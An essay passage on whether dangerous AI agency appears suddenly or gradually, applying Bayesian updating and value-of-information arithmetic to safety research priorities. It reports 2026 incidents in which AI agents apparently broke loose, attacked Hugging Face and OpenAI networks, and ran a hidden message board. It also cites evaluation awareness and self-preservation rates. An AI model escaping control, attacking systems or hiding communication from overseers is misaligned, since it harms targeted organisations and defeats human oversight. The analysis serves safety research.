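Someone who relies on continuity has to notice if it fails, but Yudkowsky doubts that people will agree on any sign. His 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10%. Yudkowsky thinks this is because people fear looking foolish. A fire alarm helps because everyone then knows that everyone else thinks it acceptable to leave.

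Yudkowsky expects AI to produce warning signs but no clear alarm, because each advance will have an innocent explanation, such as that the task was easier than people had thought. Experts close to the work can be wrong too. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Researchers who plan to prepare later therefore have no definite date to start. Yudkowsky advises them to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best alignment scheme they can, and then to publish it even if it has flaws.

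Grace (2021) replies that people rarely escape danger this way, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She thinks people act on most risks because evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few of them accept the embarrassment of speaking first. Each person can choose how early in that process to act, and can correct for the general bias towards looking calm.

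The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would show human-level AI was getting close. The forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that canaries help only if there is ample time between these advances and the arrival of such AI. The same objection applies to any plan to change research priorities when a signal appears. If preparation takes three years, the signal has to come more than three years before the AI it warns of.

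The events of 2026 partly support both Yudkowsky and Grace. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, a columnist recalls deciding in May that it would be premature, or even scaremongering, to write about AI as an existential threat, but doing so after the July intrusions. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* observes that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. The attack hardly came up when Sam Altman visited Congress afterward, according to reporters' accounts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*.

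According to a Los Angeles Times commentary, *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026), public demand for regulation rose sharply only after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that drew more than 150 million views. One person speaking out after months of incidents fits Grace's account well. But his post wasn't a measurement, and Yudkowsky had predicted that public alarm would not track the evidence closely.

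Whether the incident was a warning sign of dangerous agency also remained arguable. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word "rogue" because it unhelpfully treats software like a person. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly and that the agents followed a logical path to an outside server.

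A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Research groups can prepare in a similar way by writing down, before seeing a result, how much it would change their estimate and what they would do differently.

### Updating with numbers

The calculation takes one line if the group works in odds, the probability of threshold onset divided by the probability of gradual onset:

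new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are illustrative. A group starts with a 30% probability of a threshold, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. It then sees a smooth trend in task horizons, which it considers 1.5 times as likely under gradual onset as under a threshold. Dividing by 1.5 gives odds of 0.29, a probability of about 22%. Next, it sees a jump in ability that persists across several scoring methods and random seeds, which it considers four times as likely under a threshold. Multiplying by four raises the odds to 1.14 and the probability to about 53%.

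The group also has to say what its work is worth:

| Value of one extra unit of work | If onset is a threshold | If onset is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Advance preparation | 10 | 2 |
| Iterative work | 3 | 6 |

If p is the probability of a threshold, the expected value of preparation is 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p. The expected value of iterative work is 3p + 6(1 − p), or 6 − 3p. They are equal when p = 4/11, or about 36%.

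| Stage | Probability of a threshold | Preparation | Iterative work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 4.4 | 5.1 | Iterative work |
| After the smooth trend | 22% | 3.8 | 5.3 | Iterative work |
| After the jump | 53% | 6.3 | 4.4 | Preparation |

Both results change the group's estimate, but only the jump changes its plan. The further a group's estimate is from the break-even point, the stronger an observation must be to change the plan. At 30%, a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of a threshold is enough. At 22% it takes a ratio of 2, and a group that started at 5% would need nearly 11. Two groups can therefore agree on how strongly a result favours a threshold even though only one of them should change its plan.

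### How much each observation weighs

The table applies this to the kinds of evidence researchers have or could get. The likelihood ratios are rough judgements, and a reader could reasonably halve or double the larger ones.

| Observation | Direction and strength | Reason | Main confounder | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp rise under one all-or-nothing score | Neither (about 1) | Smooth gains on single steps produce the same curve | The scoring rule | None, until someone rescores the outputs |
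| Jump in a series with one run per model size | Threshold, weak (up to 1.8) | In the earlier example, luck produced a clean jump more than half the time | Random seed | Whether to pay for repeat runs |
| Jump that survives several scores and seeds | Threshold, moderate (about 4) | Scoring and luck don't explain it, but the skill may be narrow | Gaps between model sizes | Whether to move staff to preparation |
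| New models on the horizon trend | Gradual, weak (about 1.5) | It counts against jumps in agency but not against a steep risk curve | Wide error margins | How often to test |
| New model far above the horizon trend | Threshold, moderate (about 4) | Steady growth would rarely produce it | Unreleased models and uncounted cheating | How wide to make safety margins |
| Internal precursor before a skill appears | Neither (about 1) | A skill can have a precursor whether harm then rises suddenly or slowly | Other reasons for the precursor to form | Whether to build an early alarm |
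| Slow growth of evaluation awareness with size | Gradual, very weak (about 1.1) | The studies used small models and partly measured prompt format | Prompt format | How far to trust behavioural tests |
| Self-preservation rates that swing between versions | Neither (about 1) | Each company's training explains the swings under either view | Training on known scenarios | Whether to keep some scenarios secret |
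| Attack rates of 6.3%, then 29.2%, in two models | Neither (about 1) | A curve and a step both fit two points | Differences in skill and training data | Which other models to test |
| Incidents of rising severity | Gradual, weak (about 2) | Smaller harms came first, but perhaps only three or four events are independent | Faulty tests and late disclosure | How far to rely on learning from accidents |

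Several observations that favour neither view could still change an important decision. For example, a high rate of attacks in simulation is a good reason to strengthen isolation immediately, whether dangerous agency appears at a threshold or gradually.

### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

Multiplying all the ratios in the table together would be a mistake, because many of the observations share a cause. For example, ten models on the same horizon trend share training methods, and METR tests them on largely the same tasks, so the later ones add much less evidence than the first. If the group counted them as ten separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio would be 58, and the probability of a threshold would fall too far, from 30% to under 1%.

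Smooth trends are also limited as evidence against a threshold. Suppose the group's 30% for a threshold consists of 15% for jumps in agency and 15% for a steep risk curve. A smooth trend has a 90% chance under a steep curve or gradual onset, but only a 30% chance if agency jumps, which gives the overall ratio of 1.5 in favor of gradual onset. Because a smooth trend is equally likely under a steep curve and gradual onset, the odds between those two stay at 15 to 70 however many smooth readings come in. Even if those readings ruled out jumps entirely, they couldn't lower the probability of a threshold below about 18%.

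Splitting the hypothesis this way also changes the second update. For the ratio to start at 4, the jump in ability must be seven times as likely if agency jumps as it is under either of the other possibilities. After the smooth trend, however, jumps in agency account for only a quarter of the threshold probability, so the ratio falls to 2.5 and the group ends at 42% instead of 53%. Preparation is still the better choice, but a slightly weaker result would have left the plan unchanged.

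People also dispute the likelihoods. The columnist in DT Next writes that AI models could not have gone rogue in these ways six months earlier, which makes the change sound abrupt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, large waves of online activity in June and attacks on other organisations from July. They take thresholds seriously, but their timeline looks more like a build-up, though a very quick one. If Higgins is right that poor restrictions explain the attack, the attack may be only weak evidence about either kind of onset.

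These readings lead to different plans. Starting from a 30% probability of threshold onset, a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of gradual onset lowers the estimate to 12.5%, a ratio of 1 leaves it at 30%, and a ratio of 2 in favour of a threshold raises it to 46%. Only the last estimate favours preparation. Averaging the three would hide the disagreement. It is more useful for each person to forecast the next year's incidents from their own reading, since the forecasts will differ and comparing them with what happens can show whose likelihoods were better.

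The two possible errors also lead to different losses. In the example, choosing iterative work when there is a threshold loses 7 per unit, while choosing preparation when onset is gradual loses 4. The break-even probability of a threshold is therefore 4/11, the second loss divided by the sum of the two. If higher stakes make preparation under a threshold worth 100 instead of 10, the break-even probability falls to about 4%. None of the observations would then change the plan, because the group's estimate never falls that low.

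The value of preparation depends on how likely it is to work as well as on the stakes. If early work on a system nobody has seen is only a tenth as likely to help, the 100 goes back to 10. People who agree about onset can therefore still disagree about which research to prioritize.

In the example so far, every unit of work is as valuable as the last. In practice, the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next few, which favours dividing effort between the two kinds of work. If the value of each kind grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the best share for preparation is a² / (a² + b²), where a and b are the expected values per unit from before.

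| Probability of a threshold | Best share for preparation | Best share for iterative work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 57% |
| 22% | 33% | 67% |
| 36% | 50% | 50% |
| 53% | 67% | 33% |

The smooth trend now moves a tenth of the budget. But a group that ignored it and kept the 43% share would lose less than half a percent of the total value, probably less than it would lose by reassigning people. Ignoring the jump as well would lose about 3%. A group that did only iterative work would lose more than 40% after the jump. The exact estimate therefore matters much less as long as neither kind of work's share gets close to zero.

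### What to measure next

A measurement can improve a research plan only if some possible result would change the plan. The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing a plan after seeing the result instead of before. It sets an upper limit on the resources worth spending on the measurement.

Suppose the group is still at 22%, before it has seen the jump, and must choose one kind of work, as in the simpler example. It could first run the experiment that looks for a jump under several scores and seeds. Suppose the experiment finds a jump 60% of the time under threshold onset and 15% of the time under gradual onset, which gives a positive result the ratio of 4 used earlier. The overall chance of a positive result is then 25%. After a positive result, the group switches to preparation and gains 6.3 − 4.4, or about 1.9 per unit of work. Otherwise it keeps its plan and gains nothing.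 The value of information is therefore a quarter of 1.9, or about 0.47 per unit. If the group has 100 units to spend, it would be worth giving up as many as eight to run the experiment, and only about 23 to run a perfect test.

Delay can remove the experiment's value. If waiting for the result halves the value of preparation under threshold onset from 10 to 5, preparation is worth only 3.6 after a positive result, compared with 4.4 for iterative work. The group would keep its plan whatever the result, so it would have no reason to run the experiment. This is the strongest form of Yudkowsky's case against "later". The remedy is to start some preparation before the evidence arrives, and to prefer measurements that take weeks over ones that take years.

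On these grounds, the measurements most worth buying next are, in order:

1. **More models in AISI's simulated supply-chain attack.** A few hundred runs on a model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would help to show whether the attack rate follows a curve or a step. The scenarios already exist, and the test concerns harmful actions instead of exam scores. OpenAI would have to provide a suitable checkpoint.
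2. **Matched artificial and realistic tests.** These rank high because the interpretation of almost every other behavioural result depends on whether models act differently when they recognise a test.
3. **Near misses over a longer period.** Companies already hold most of the records, so the main cost is access and reading time. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki page, where the agents had started a message board in May. It also reports that agents attacked OpenAI's own internal networks, outside the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine. Earlier and smaller events of this kind are what gradual onset predicts, so finding them or failing to find them would be informative.
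4. **Repeated runs of one training recipe.** Testing several sizes, seeds and checkpoints on secret scenarios is the most direct way to learn whether harmful propensities appear suddenly. It ranks lower because it is expensive and slow, and because affordable models may be too small to show the change.
5. **Longer tasks for measuring horizons.** Developers need these to set safety margins, and they could reveal a model far above the trend. But another model on the trend would leave most research plans as they are.
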